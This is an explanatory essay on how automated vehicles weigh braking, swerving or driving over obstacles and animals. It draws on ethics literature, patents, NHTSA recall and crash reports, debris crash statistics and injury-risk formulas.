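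Other opponents of swerving accept this exception. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds that a car should not swerve into other people even to save a larger number, but says it should swerve if that puts no one else at risk. The Stanford HAI interview gives the example of a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle when nothing is coming the other way.

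The rule is also hard to confine to true dilemmas, because the car would first have to establish that every path ends in a collision. That takes much of the knowledge about verges and neighbouring lanes that Davnall thinks the car lacks. Without it, the car can either brake every time and hit some obstacles it could have missed, or steer whenever a path is likely enough to be clear and sometimes be wrong.

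One philosophical reply defends studying dilemmas without disputing the advice to brake. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, classes Davnall's view as a version of the objection that trolley-style crashes will not happen. He counters it with an argument from Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, which appeared a few weeks before Davnall's article. Keeling treats the cases as idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, that help people work out their priorities even if they never occur. But Davnall's main point is that the two options carry very unequal risks, which an idealised case with two certain outcomes leaves out.

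### Slowing down before the dilemma arises

Techdirt also quotes Chatham as saying that a car facing such a choice has usually made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. In *Disarming the Trolley Problem*, Johansson and Nilsson (2016) turn this idea into a design requirement that the car estimate how well it could currently handle a surprise and drive accordingly. Engineers would then limit the risk of a surprise that the car cannot handle, as they do for other safety goals. Davnall adopts the proposal for narrow lanes and sharp corners, where the car should go slowly enough to make an emergency stop without leaving its lane.

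Driving slowly enough to stop in lane increases travel time. The estimates here assume that a car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road after a delay of 0.3 s, and that it normally passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h. To be able to stop for someone who steps out 10 m ahead, it has to slow to about 38 km/h, which adds 23 seconds per kilometre. To be able to stop within 5 m, it has to slow to about 25 km/h, which adds 74 seconds per kilometre and doubles the travel time. A car could drive this slowly for a few hundred metres beside a school, but few passengers would want it to do so all the way across a city.

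Keeping a longer gap costs less than fitting stronger brakes. The car that met the crate at 90 km/h needed 47 m to stop but had only 35 m. Following the truck 12 m further back, about half a second at that speed, would have given it enough room. In dense traffic, though, other drivers are likely to move into the gap.

Slower driving also affects other people, such as drivers who overtake impatiently. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* argues more broadly that every manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk, and that engineers neglect this by focusing on avoiding collisions, as do philosophers by focusing on unavoidable ones. Johansson and Nilsson aim only to make dilemmas acceptably rare. Some will remain because a car can control its own speed and position but not those of an oncoming truck.

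### The oncoming truck

In a case Davnall takes from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for an automated car with five people inside. The car can escape by swerving onto the pavement, where it would probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Davnall calls it perhaps the hardest case of its kind.

The case falls outside Davnall's main argument because the car's motion is no longer the chief source of danger. Even if the car stops, she writes, the truck will hit it with great force. Whether the car should swerve depends on the truck's distance and whether it is still drifting, the width of the road, the height of the kerb, and who or what else is nearby. If there is enough distance and the kerb is low, Davnall accepts that it may be safer to mount the kerb and then make an emergency stop. In a narrow or crowded street, the car may have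 nowhere safe to go.

In this case, she still recommends braking hard first, because a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck driver gets more room to correct. The car would then perhaps steer, so this rule is weaker than the one for a single vehicle.

Braking may help the occupants more than Davnall allows. Suppose both vehicles are doing 50 km/h, the truck is 20 times as heavy as the car, and they stay together after the impact. If the car does not brake, its velocity changes by about 95 km/h in the crash. Engineers call this change delta-v and use it to predict injuries. If the car has stopped, its delta-v is about 48 km/h, for which Richards estimates a 3 per cent risk of death in a frontal impact. The real risk is probably higher, because a truck's high front can ride over a car's crumple zone. If the truck is doing 80 km/h, even a stopped car has a delta-v of 76 km/h, which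 makes Davnall's pessimism more reasonable.

Lawlor's version of the case includes probabilities. Staying in the lane brings a 90 per cent chance of a collision, in which each of the five occupants would have a 40 per cent chance of dying. Swerving brings a 10 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, who would then have a 10 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is therefore 1.8 for staying and 0.01 for swerving. Lawlor still opposes the swerve, because he considers it wrong to impose more than a negligible risk on a person on the pavement to save others, and he does not regard the pedestrian's 1 per cent risk of death as negligible.

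His objection would hold even if the car could swerve with perfect control. Davnall's objection to swerving, by contrast, rests on poor control and poor information, so it weakens as tyres, sensors and maps improve.

### The tarpaulin and the truck behind

Davnall acknowledges one direct risk of hard braking, which is that a vehicle following too closely may run into the back of the car. She considers this risk serious but usually limited. Both vehicles start at about the same speed, so the impact is normally mild, and the boot absorbs some of it. The law generally blames the driver behind. Lawlor likewise holds that every driver has a duty to leave enough room for the vehicle ahead to brake suddenly.

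People can still be injured in a rear-end collision, whoever is to blame. Davnall mentions whiplash, which can be severe, and the motorcyclist who ran into the braking Zoox vehicle in San Francisco had no crumple zone to protect him. In the simulations for *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, emergency braking never caused a collision, but the scenarios centred on a vehicle braking ahead and on traffic crossing the road, so they were poor tests of the risk of being hit from behind.

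To show the difficulty, Davnall imagines a tarpaulin blowing off a vehicle in the next lane and landing in front of the car, which a large truck is tailgating. If only the outcome matters, the car should not brake so sharply that the truck hits it, but it should still slow as much as it safely can because the tarpaulin will briefly block its view.

How hard the car brakes can determine whether the truck behind hits it. Say both are doing 90 km/h, 10 m apart, and the truck driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the truck hits it at a relative speed of about 36 km/h. If the car brakes half as hard, the truck only just avoids touching it. A rule that the car must always brake at full force would prevent it from braking more gently, even when the only thing ahead is a sheet of plastic.

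Davnall admits that an emergency stop is more likely to be the more harmful option in cases like this than in those with a single vehicle. She still leans towards braking hard for whatever is ahead as a general policy. The alternative is to let the software decide which objects are "worth the risk" of hitting, and every car of that model would repeat the software's mistakes.

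## When is it safer to drive over or through the obstacle?

Driving over an obstacle is the safest response when contact would do little harm and both braking and swerving would put someone at risk, as with a plastic bag on a busy motorway. A concrete block doesn't qualify because hitting it would do serious harm. Much of what falls onto roads is more solid than a bag but less solid than a block, and the vehicle may have only a second or two to decide how solid it is.

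Engineers have wanted automated vehicles to drive over some objects so that they don't have to avoid everything. In *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application for Waymo, Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018) complain that automated vehicles often stop abruptly or change lanes for objects they could have driven over. The sudden stops can cause crashes with the traffic behind.

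### What makes contact acceptable

An automated vehicle should first check whether it would touch the obstacle at all. An ordinary car has roughly 15 cm of space under its floor and 1.4 m between its tyres, so it can straddle a brick or a small block of wood. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², it can move half a metre to line up with the obstacle in 0.45 s without leaving its lane, while a full 2 m swerve takes 0.9 s. Hard braking lowers the car's nose by a few centimetres, so the car should slow down early and release the brakes before it reaches the obstacle.

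*In-path Obstacle Detection And Avoidance System* (Chen, Hudecek and colleagues, 2021), a Zoox patent application, describes how software could make this check. The vehicle measures the object's highest point above the road and compares it with a series of zones around its own body. The outer zones are plain boxes, which are quick to compute. The innermost zone follows the vehicle's shape, so a rock too tall for one part of the underside may still fit beneath another. The further the object reaches into the zones, the slower the vehicle must go. The same method covers potholes and overhanging branches.

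If the vehicle can't clear the object, mass and stiffness matter. When a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits a loose object of mass m and carries it along, the car's speed changes by

Δv = v · m / (M + m)

An 1,800 kg car that hits a 20 kg crate at 90 km/h slows by only about 1 km/h, far too little to hurt anyone inside. The danger depends on where the force goes. Cardboard folds and spreads the force out, while a steel edge concentrates it on a tyre, a steering arm or, in most electric cars, the battery under the floor. A burst tyre or broken steering can send the car into the next lane, exposing its occupants and any motorcyclist there to the risk the car avoided by not swerving.

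The crate may also cross into oncoming traffic after the car hits it. Once pushed up to 90 km/h, it carries as much energy as if it had fallen from 32 m. In their patent claims, Ferguson and colleagues define an object as "drivable" if the vehicle can drive over it without damage to the vehicle. This definition leaves out harm to other road users, so it would include a strip of tyre that passes harmlessly under the car and then hits the rider behind.

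Chen and colleagues allow the planner to weigh contact against its alternatives. In one example, a bush sticks out into the lane while oncoming traffic is heavy. The software assigns one penalty to touching the bush and another to crossing the line, then picks the action with the lower penalty. Contact is acceptable if the object is inanimate and unlikely to damage the vehicle, and if the overlap is small, with suggested limits of one, two or five inches. Otherwise the vehicle calls a remote operator, who can help with a blocked street but cannot respond in time to a crate 1.4 seconds away.

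A recall suggests that Waymo has built something like the design in its patent application. In May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen if, among other conditions, the perception software gave the pole a "low damage score". The software underestimated the damage from hitting a large, rigid pole fixed to the ground. Waymo updated the software and maps of all 672 affected vehicles.

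### From a plastic bag to a flooded road

An empty plastic bag can't harm the car, so the only reason for caution is that the bag may not be empty. Slowing gently has little downside and gives the sensors more time to detect whether the bag moves in the wind.

A tyre tread is harder to judge because, although it may be lower than the car's floor, it often contains steel wire, and a front wheel can flip it up into the underside or throw it out behind the car. A car should straddle it if it can. In March 2023, a Waymo test vehicle with a driver aboard hit tyre scrap at 64 mph (103 km/h) near a motorway interchange in California, without reported injuries, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA.

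The slope of a metal ramp forces the wheels upwards, even when the ramp is low enough to look harmless. If the ramp rises 10 cm over a length of one metre, a wheel travelling at 75 mph (121 km/h) climbs it in 0.03 s, at an average upward speed of 3.4 m/s. At a quarter of the driving speed, the wheel rises a quarter as fast, so braking before contact helps a great deal even when the car cannot stop in time.

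Small animals do little damage to a car. Ferguson and colleagues put squirrels and birds in a separate class, "not drivable but likely to move". The vehicle slows to give the animal time to leave, and brakes harder or steers around it if it stays. Chen and colleagues would make the vehicle stop for a small animal even when it could straddle a rock of the same size, because the animal might move.

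By the formula above, hitting a 70 kg deer changes the speed of a car doing 90 km/h by only about 3 km/h, but the deer is a danger to the people inside because the front of the car strikes its legs and its body can come over the bonnet into the windscreen. American road-safety agencies still tell drivers to brake firmly and stay in their lane, because a car that leaves its lane may hit a tree or another vehicle, which they consider worse than hitting a deer. Several states use the slogan "Don't veer for deer". Wisconsin makes an exception for motorcyclists, because they have no car body to protect them.

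This advice assumes a startled human driver. An automated vehicle that has already checked the next lane could sometimes steer around a deer safely, though the deer may run the same way and others may follow it. A moose is taller and several times heavier than a deer, so the case for steering around it is stronger.

Sensors can detect the surface of muddy standing water but not its depth. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide displaces about 800 kg of water for every 10 cm that the water rises above its floor. If the floor is 17 cm above the road and the car weighs two tonnes, water 30 cm deep reduces the load on the tyres, and therefore their grip, by about half. At just over 40 cm, the car floats, at least until water leaks in.

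On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for a bag that might hold something, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept them away from faster roads when flooding was likely.

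Too much caution can leave a car stranded. A few weeks later, a Waymo stalled at water on a road in Austin. Witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today said human drivers in the next lane went through without difficulty.

### What the crash records can and cannot settle

The best figures comparing hitting debris with avoiding it come from *The Safety Impact of Road Debris*, which the AAA Foundation, the American Automobile Association's research charity, published in November 2025. National crash databases don't record whether debris played a part, so the researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan, the only state they knew of that publishes its reports in full. They worked out how often crashes that might have involved debris actually did, then applied those proportions to national data for 2018 to 2023.

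| Type of crash | Crashes | Injuries | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object falling from or thrown up by another vehicle | 139,701 | 13,419 | 101 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 145,436 | 11,114 | 122 | 0.8 |
| Vehicle crashed after avoiding an object | 34,586 | 8,269 | 210 | 6.1 |
| All debris crashes | 319,724 | 32,802 | 433 | 1.4 |

Crashes that followed an attempt to avoid an obstacle, usually by swerving, accounted for 11 per cent of the total but 49 per cent of the deaths. They were about seven times as likely to kill someone as crashes in which a vehicle hit an object lying in the road. The researchers cautiously conclude that hitting debris may sometimes be less dangerous than suddenly trying to avoid it.

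The estimate of 210 deaths rests on few cases. Only seven of the Michigan reports concerned a fatal crash after avoidance, and five of those involved debris. The researchers pooled these seven with 53 serious-injury crashes because debris involvement did not differ statistically significantly between the two levels of severity. Debris was involved in 28 per cent of the pooled crashes, and applying that proportion to the 744 deaths in the national data gives 210. Using the fatal crashes alone would have given about 530. The study's margin of error runs from 21 to 49 deaths a year.

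A larger problem is that crash databases omit drivers who swerve around a ladder or drive over a piece of rubber without crashing. The table therefore shows how severe crashes are once they happen, but not how likely each response is to end in one. Choosing the least harmful response requires both.

These figures would favor swerving if drivers tried to avoid objects in the road more than about 1.7 times (210/122) as often as they ran into or over them, because avoidance would then have been less deadly per attempt. The crash databases don't record how often drivers did either, but drivers who see something in the road probably avoid it far more often than they hit it, so the ratio could easily be higher than 1.7.

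Even with both numbers, the comparison would be unfair, because drivers are more likely to swerve for a sofa than for a strip of rubber, and some of those who died swerving might also have died hitting the sofa. The drivers were also human, and people often swerve without looking. The study therefore supports a warning against swerving blindly, but it is weak evidence against steering into a lane that the vehicle has checked. Robotaxi companies could make a fairer comparison because their vehicles also record the encounters that end well.

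Live animals are missing from the table as well, because the researchers counted only dead ones as debris.

### Seeing a small object in time

None of this helps if the vehicle detects the object too late. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset devoted mainly to this problem. The team, based largely at Daimler, placed 37 kinds of object, including a pallet and a football, on streets in 13 settings and filmed them with a pair of cameras. Their method detected obstacles as low as 5 cm from 20 m away. They treated some flatter objects as harmless and left them out of the results, although a flat piece of metal can cut a tyre.

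On a dry road, a car can stop within 20 m from about 56 km/h if its brakes respond in 0.3 s. In that distance, a car at 90 km/h could at most shift sideways to straddle the object. Much of the limit is optical, because through the lenses in that experiment an object 5 cm high covers about six pixels at 20 m and only one at 100 m.

Later work has extended the range. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with a type of lidar that also measures speed, tests detection in three distance bands out to 400 m. The stated reason for 400 m is that it gives 15 seconds of warning at 60 mph (97 km/h). An emergency stop from that speed takes about 45 m, so a vehicle that sees an obstacle at 400 m can stop so gently that the driver behind barely notices. *TruckDrive* (2026), recorded on highways, tests whether methods developed mainly for city streets still work at such distances and speeds.

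A sensor that detects vehicles at long range won't necessarily detect debris at the same distance. A block of wood 20 cm wide and 15 cm high shows about a ninetieth of the area of the back of a car. Measuring speed helps to detect a deer walking towards the road, but not a block lying still, which has the same speed as the road beneath it. The object may also be of a kind that was absent from the software's training data. Pinggera and colleagues included nine such objects in their test set, and later benchmarks such as SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) focused mainly on unfamiliar objects.

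A detector can be made more sensitive, but it will then report more shadows and bags as obstacles. How sure should a vehicle be before it drives on? Suppose it has time to stop. Call the harm of braking hard for nothing B, the harm of hitting a solid object at full speed L, and the probability that the object is solid p. Driving on does less expected harm when

p · L < B, or p < B / L

If hitting the object would be ten times as bad as braking needlessly, the vehicle should drive on only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the object is harmless. Ferguson and colleagues give 0.9 as an example of the confidence needed to call an object drivable, and 0.8 if the car can straddle it.

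But B depends on the traffic behind. On an empty road B is close to zero, so the vehicle should brake for almost anything. With a lorry close behind, as in Davnall's tarpaulin case, B may be large. With a single fixed threshold, the vehicle will either drive over too many obstacles in the first case or brake for too many in the second. This matters in practice because rear-end collisions recur in fleet data. Ferguson and colleagues also describe a smoother version, in which the vehicle slows more as its uncertainty increases. This suits most debris because it reduces both the force of an impact and the surprise to the driver behind.

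The classifier also needs labelled examples to learn which objects are drivable. Ferguson and colleagues propose labelling them automatically, by recording whether the vehicle itself or other vehicles drove over the object. This takes little effort, but people also drive over objects they failed to see, and the software would learn to treat those objects as drivable.

### Did the car decide, or did it fail to see?

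Two accidents with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) show how hard this is to tell from outside. Despite its name, the system is driver assistance.

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out to cross the United States with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in control. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*, reports that about 60 miles into the trip their Model Y hit a metal ramp at roughly 75 mph without braking or swerving. The car left the ground, and the impact sheared off a bracket in the front suspension. The battery later failed, and a workshop estimated the repairs at over $22,000. About $17,000 of that was for the battery, but its error codes showed a fault from well before the accident. The impact may only have hastened the battery's failure, so the full bill may overstate the damage from driving over the ramp.

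In August 2026 another owner posted a video of his Tesla driving over a log at 32 mph (51 km/h) on a wet, foggy country road. The log lay across the lane, so the car could not straddle it. Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* reports that the car neither braked nor steered. The car was running a version of the software compressed to fit the computer in older cars. The owner wrote that he should have been paying attention, but that the car should have stopped.

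A car that drives straight on at constant speed may not have detected the object. It may also have mistaken the object for something soft or flat, as the Waymo software underrated the pole. Or it may have recognised a solid obstacle but calculated that every other path was worse. All three look the same on video. The third is the least plausible for the log, since a car at that speed can stop in about 26 m even with half the usual grip, and Electrek mentions no vehicle close behind. Telling the first two apart would require the car's internal data.

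That data may not give a clear answer either. If the system is a chain of modules, engineers can look up whether the perception software listed an object and what class it assigned. Tesla's single network doesn't have to produce a separate judgement such as "log, solid". Engineers can rerun the scene and study what the network responds to, but this is more like running an experiment than reading a record.

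A car that shifts half a metre to put a brick between its wheels has almost certainly detected it. In December 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco approached a vacuum cleaner lying across a lane line, braked, and hit it with a front tyre at 24 mph, according to a crash report published by NHTSA (2025). The braking suggests that the software had detected something. It is unclear from the report how the software classified the object, or whether it chose to hit it or braked too late to stop. In Tempe, Arizona, another Waymo damaged a tyre on an object described in the company's report to NHTSA as "a small rectangular object".

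Such reports may become rarer. NHTSA at first required companies to report any physical contact, but it has applied reporting thresholds since June 2025, as IIHS notes. Minor contact with debris may now fall below them. The two Waymo recalls were more informative because the company had examined its own data and stated that the car had detected the water and that its software could underrate the danger of a pole. Without such disclosures, outsiders can seldom tell why a vehicle drove over something.

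### Animals in the road

Courts tend to be unsympathetic to drivers who endanger people for the sake of an animal. In 2014 a Quebec jury convicted a woman who had stopped in the left lane of a motorway to help some ducklings, after a motorcyclist and his daughter hit her car and died. German traffic rules forbid braking hard without a compelling reason when someone is behind. A small animal often doesn't count as one, so a driver who brakes hard for it and is hit from behind may have to pay for part of the damage.

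The size of an animal affects whether swerving to avoid it is justified. In 1996, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a driver's insurance claim for a crash that happened when he swerved to avoid a hare. In 2007, it held that swerving to avoid a fox was not necessarily gross negligence. In both cases the court considered whether the animal threatened the car enough to justify swerving, and gave no weight to the animal's own interest in surviving.

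Some ethicists think automated vehicles should take harm to animals into account. The machine ethicist Oliver Bendel argued in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals* (2014) that designers should consider animals as well as people when they build systems that brake or steer. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse use self-driving cars as an example in *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022). They argue that if an animal can feel pain, its pain counts morally, whether or not hitting it would damage the car. A cost function that includes only people and property gives no weight to a duck's pain.

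Braking hard for an animal can endanger the people in the car. Passengers have not agreed to take that risk for every pigeon, and even a small risk repeated across a whole fleet will eventually injure someone. This is a strong reason not to brake hard on a motorway with a lorry behind. It matters much less on a quiet street, where braking from 30 km/h delays the car by a few seconds and giving even a very small weight to the animal would be enough to justify it.

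The law tends to rank people strictly above animals. A vehicle that followed this ranking exactly would never brake for a duck, because braking always carries some tiny risk to a person. To let the vehicle brake for animals, its designers would need to set a level of human risk low enough to ignore.

Two deaths in 2025 and 2026 were of the easy kind. On 27 October 2025, a Waymo that had stopped for passengers in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat well known in the neighbourhood. Waymo said at first that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away, but surveillance video described by Mission Local (2025) shows the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched by the front tyre to coax it out, then stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off.

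Tracking software commonly keeps an object on its list for a while after losing sight of it. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, was therefore too general when she told Mission Local that automated vehicles lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. It is not known whether Waymo's software ever detected the cat. Some Mission Local readers replied that a human driver might have missed it too. Cars kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to an official quoted in a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

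In the spring of 2026, a car that Avride was testing in Austin, Texas, killed a duck near a park lake. A person was in the driver's seat. A resident said the car never slowed down and had earlier run a stop sign. Avride, citing the vehicle's data, denied that the car had run the stop sign (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). The company told FOX 7 Austin that it had removed some streets from its tests and was evaluating technical fixes (*Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck*). It didn't say whether the software had detected the duck.

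The Waymo was stationary, so it didn't need to brake or swerve, and waiting a little longer would have put almost nobody at risk. Even if harm to the cat is ignored, a person crouching beside a wheel is reason enough to stay put, because next time a child could be under the car.

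## How can a vehicle estimate the harm of each response?

The usual measure for comparing braking, swerving and driving over is risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) calculates the risk to every road user for each candidate trajectory. Its harm scale runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm) and excludes property damage.

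Cellina and colleagues apply the same calculation to their track tests of emergency brakes, multiplying the probability that the brakes fail at a given speed by the probability of injury at that speed. They assume that the car doesn't slow at all before impact, so they overstate the danger when the brakes act late but still slow the car.

### How likely is a collision?

The calculation starts with a forecast of where other road users will be. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell curve of other possible positions around it. For each moment of a planned trajectory, the software adds up the probabilities of all the positions where the road user's outline would overlap the vehicle's.

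In the crate case, suppose again that there is a 30 per cent chance that the object detected in the next lane is a motorcyclist. If the car swerves, its centre will pass 2.5 m from the rider's predicted position. A car 1.8 m wide and a motorcycle 0.8 m wide touch when their centres are 1.3 m apart, so they collide only if the rider is at least 1.2 m closer than predicted. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.65 m, there is a 3.2 per cent chance that the rider is that close. Multiplying this by the 30 per cent chance that the object is a motorcyclist gives a collision probability of about 1 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.8 m, it would be 2 per cent.

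*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) notes that forecast errors accumulate over long horizons. The crate is only 1.4 seconds away, so a forecast up to that point is short, but a car that swerves will be in the next lane for longer than that and needs a longer, less reliable forecast.

The software also has to turn many moments into one number. Hitting the rider after 1.0 seconds and hitting the rider after 1.1 seconds are mostly the same event, so adding their probabilities would count it twice. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore take the highest value along the trajectory u:

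R(u) = max (p(u) · H(u))

Here p is the probability of a collision at each moment and H is its harm. The result is too low when the dangers are separate. If a manoeuvre has two unrelated moments with a risk of 5 per cent each, the combined risk is nearly 10 per cent, but the formula gives 5 per cent.

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed method that allows for uncertainty in the other vehicle's position, heading and speed. It covers each vehicle's outline with overlapping circles, which makes the calculation fast. The circles extend past the real outline, so the method never underestimates the probability of a collision if the forecast is right. But three circles around a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide extend about 27 cm beyond each side, so two cars that would pass half a metre apart count as colliding. This caution is sensible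 in ordinary driving, but in an emergency it makes narrow gaps seem more dangerous than they are, which biases the choice against swerving.

### From speeds to delta-v

The planned trajectory gives the car's speed at impact, and the forecast gives the other road user's. Geisslinger and colleagues combine them into the delta-v of road user A:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

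The masses of the two road users are m_A and m_B, their speeds just before impact are v_A and v_B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed, which is the difference between their speeds when both travel in the same direction (α = 0) and the sum in a head-on collision (α = 180°). Because of the fraction in front, the lighter road user has the larger change in velocity. The formula assumes that the two move off together after the impact, so it overestimates the change when they only scrape along each other.

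In the tarpaulin example, a truck ran into a hard-braking car at a relative speed of about 36 km/h. If the truck is 20 times as heavy as the car, the car's delta-v is 34 km/h and the truck's is less than 2 km/h. If a car of equal mass had been following instead, both cars would have a delta-v of 18 km/h. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's delta-v is almost equal to the car's speed, so researchers use impact speed for pedestrians.

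*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly uses delta-v and the direction of the force to sort Waymo's real and simulated collisions into four classes, from no expected injury to possible critical injuries.

A poor choice of severity measure can distort the comparison between braking and swerving. Tolksdorf and colleagues use kinetic energy in their worked example. For a rear-end collision, they subtract the square of one speed from the square of the other, but the energy released depends on the square of the difference between the speeds. When a car doing 90 km/h runs into one doing 80 km/h, their formula gives 17 times the true value. For a head-on collision at equal speeds, it gives half the true value. A planner using this measure would overrate the danger of being hit from behind and brake too little. This is easy to correct because the rest of the method works with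 any severity function.

### From delta-v to injury

The last step converts delta-v into harm with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which grades a person's worst injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). The coefficient c₀ sets how unlikely such an injury is at low speed, c₁ sets how steeply the risk rises with delta-v, and c_area adjusts for which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from US crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. They deliberately left out age and sex, and declined to rank death against a lifelong disability.

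To fit such a curve, researchers take past crashes with a known delta-v and record whether each person was seriously injured. They then find the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves this way for NHTSA using crashes from 2010 to 2015. With delta-v in miles per hour, the curve for frontal crashes has a c₀ of 6.98 and a c₁ of 0.162, so every extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of a serious injury by about 2.7.

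For pedestrians, the newest US curve comes from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, who used 202 crashes. Severe crashes were over-represented in their data, so they gave each case a weight that brought the mix of injuries into line with national figures. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height, their formula for serious or fatal injury reduces to

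P = 1 / (1 + e^(4.35 − 0.091v))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. The table shows the probability of serious or fatal injury from these formulas.

| Speed | Occupant, frontal crash (delta-v) | Occupant, rear-end crash (delta-v) | Pedestrian (impact speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.7% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 30 km/h | 1.9% | 0.9% | 16% |
| 40 km/h | 5% | 3% | 33% |
| 50 km/h | 13% | 8% | 55% |
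| 60 km/h | 28% | 21% | 75% |

A car that hits a parked car of equal mass at 40 km/h has a delta-v of 20 km/h, so its occupants have a 0.7 per cent risk, compared with 33 per cent for a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h.

Monfort and Mueller's separate curve for deaths is steeper than the one in the older research that Davnall cites. By their formula, a pedestrian is about three times as likely to die at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h, and about eleven times as likely as at 30 km/h. In the earlier example of the empty car, braking to 30 km/h and swerving with an 80 per cent chance of missing carried roughly equal risk. With the newer curve, swerving is about twice as likely as braking to kill the pedestrian.

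The risk also depends on the height of the vehicle's front, which its designers know exactly. At 56 km/h (35 mph), the risk of serious injury is 52 per cent at the bonnet height of the sample's median car and 91 per cent at that of its median pickup. Age makes a large difference too. At 43 km/h, the formula gives a risk of about 28 per cent for a 25-year-old and 58 per cent for a 70-year-old. A planner that ignores age has to use an average that is wrong for both. The sample contains nobody under 16, so the curve doesn't cover children.

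*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) confirms that side impacts are more dangerous for occupants than frontal ones. In its curves, which are fitted to German crashes, the probability of a severe or fatal injury at an impact speed of 60 km/h is about 30 per cent if the impact is to the driver's cabin and below 20 per cent if it is to the front or back. These figures use impact speed, so they don't fit into the table.

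Most older injury models cover one direction of force and one seat. An automated vehicle needs estimates for any collision it might have, so *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes* (McMurry, Cormier and colleagues) presents a single model for all directions. *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk* (Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues) does the same for motorcyclists, using data from 2,499 German collisions in which 11 per cent of riders suffered serious or fatal injuries. Its main predictor combines the speeds of both vehicles and accounts for glancing contact with a car's side.

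### The crate in numbers

The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation for the car that meets a crate at 90 km/h. Each entry is written as probability × harm = risk.

| Response | Occupants | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 | Following car: 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Swerve | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 | Motorcyclist: 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006 | 0.007 |
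| Drive over | 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.009 | Motorcyclist: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 | 0.010 |

If the car brakes, there is a 20 per cent chance that the car behind runs into it, which endangers the people in both. If it swerves, it may slide into something or hit the motorcyclist. If it drives over the crate, contact is certain, so the 0.15 is the chance that the crate is heavy enough to damage the car dangerously. Debris also poses a small risk to the motorcyclist.

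Swerving has the lowest total, so a vehicle that compares only total risk would swerve, though under other rules it would not. But the total for swerving is only 0.001 lower than for braking. If the probability of hitting the motorcyclist rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, the total for swerving becomes 0.0082 and braking is better. At 2 per cent the total is 0.013, which makes swerving the worst response.

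Small changes are enough for that to happen. If the perception software puts the chance that the object is a motorcyclist at 36 per cent instead of 30, the collision probability rises to 1.2 per cent. Adding 15 cm to the standard deviation of the forecast raises it to 2 per cent. If the robotaxi is empty, the occupants' column disappears and driving over the crate is easily the best choice, with a total of 0.001.

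### Do the predicted probabilities come true?

The software's predictions are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the cases in which it predicts a 20 per cent chance of collision end in one. Small probabilities are hard to check. To confirm that a 1 per cent risk is right to within half a percentage point, engineers would need about 1,500 comparable swerves. They can get that many only in simulation, where the result depends on how the simulated traffic behaves.

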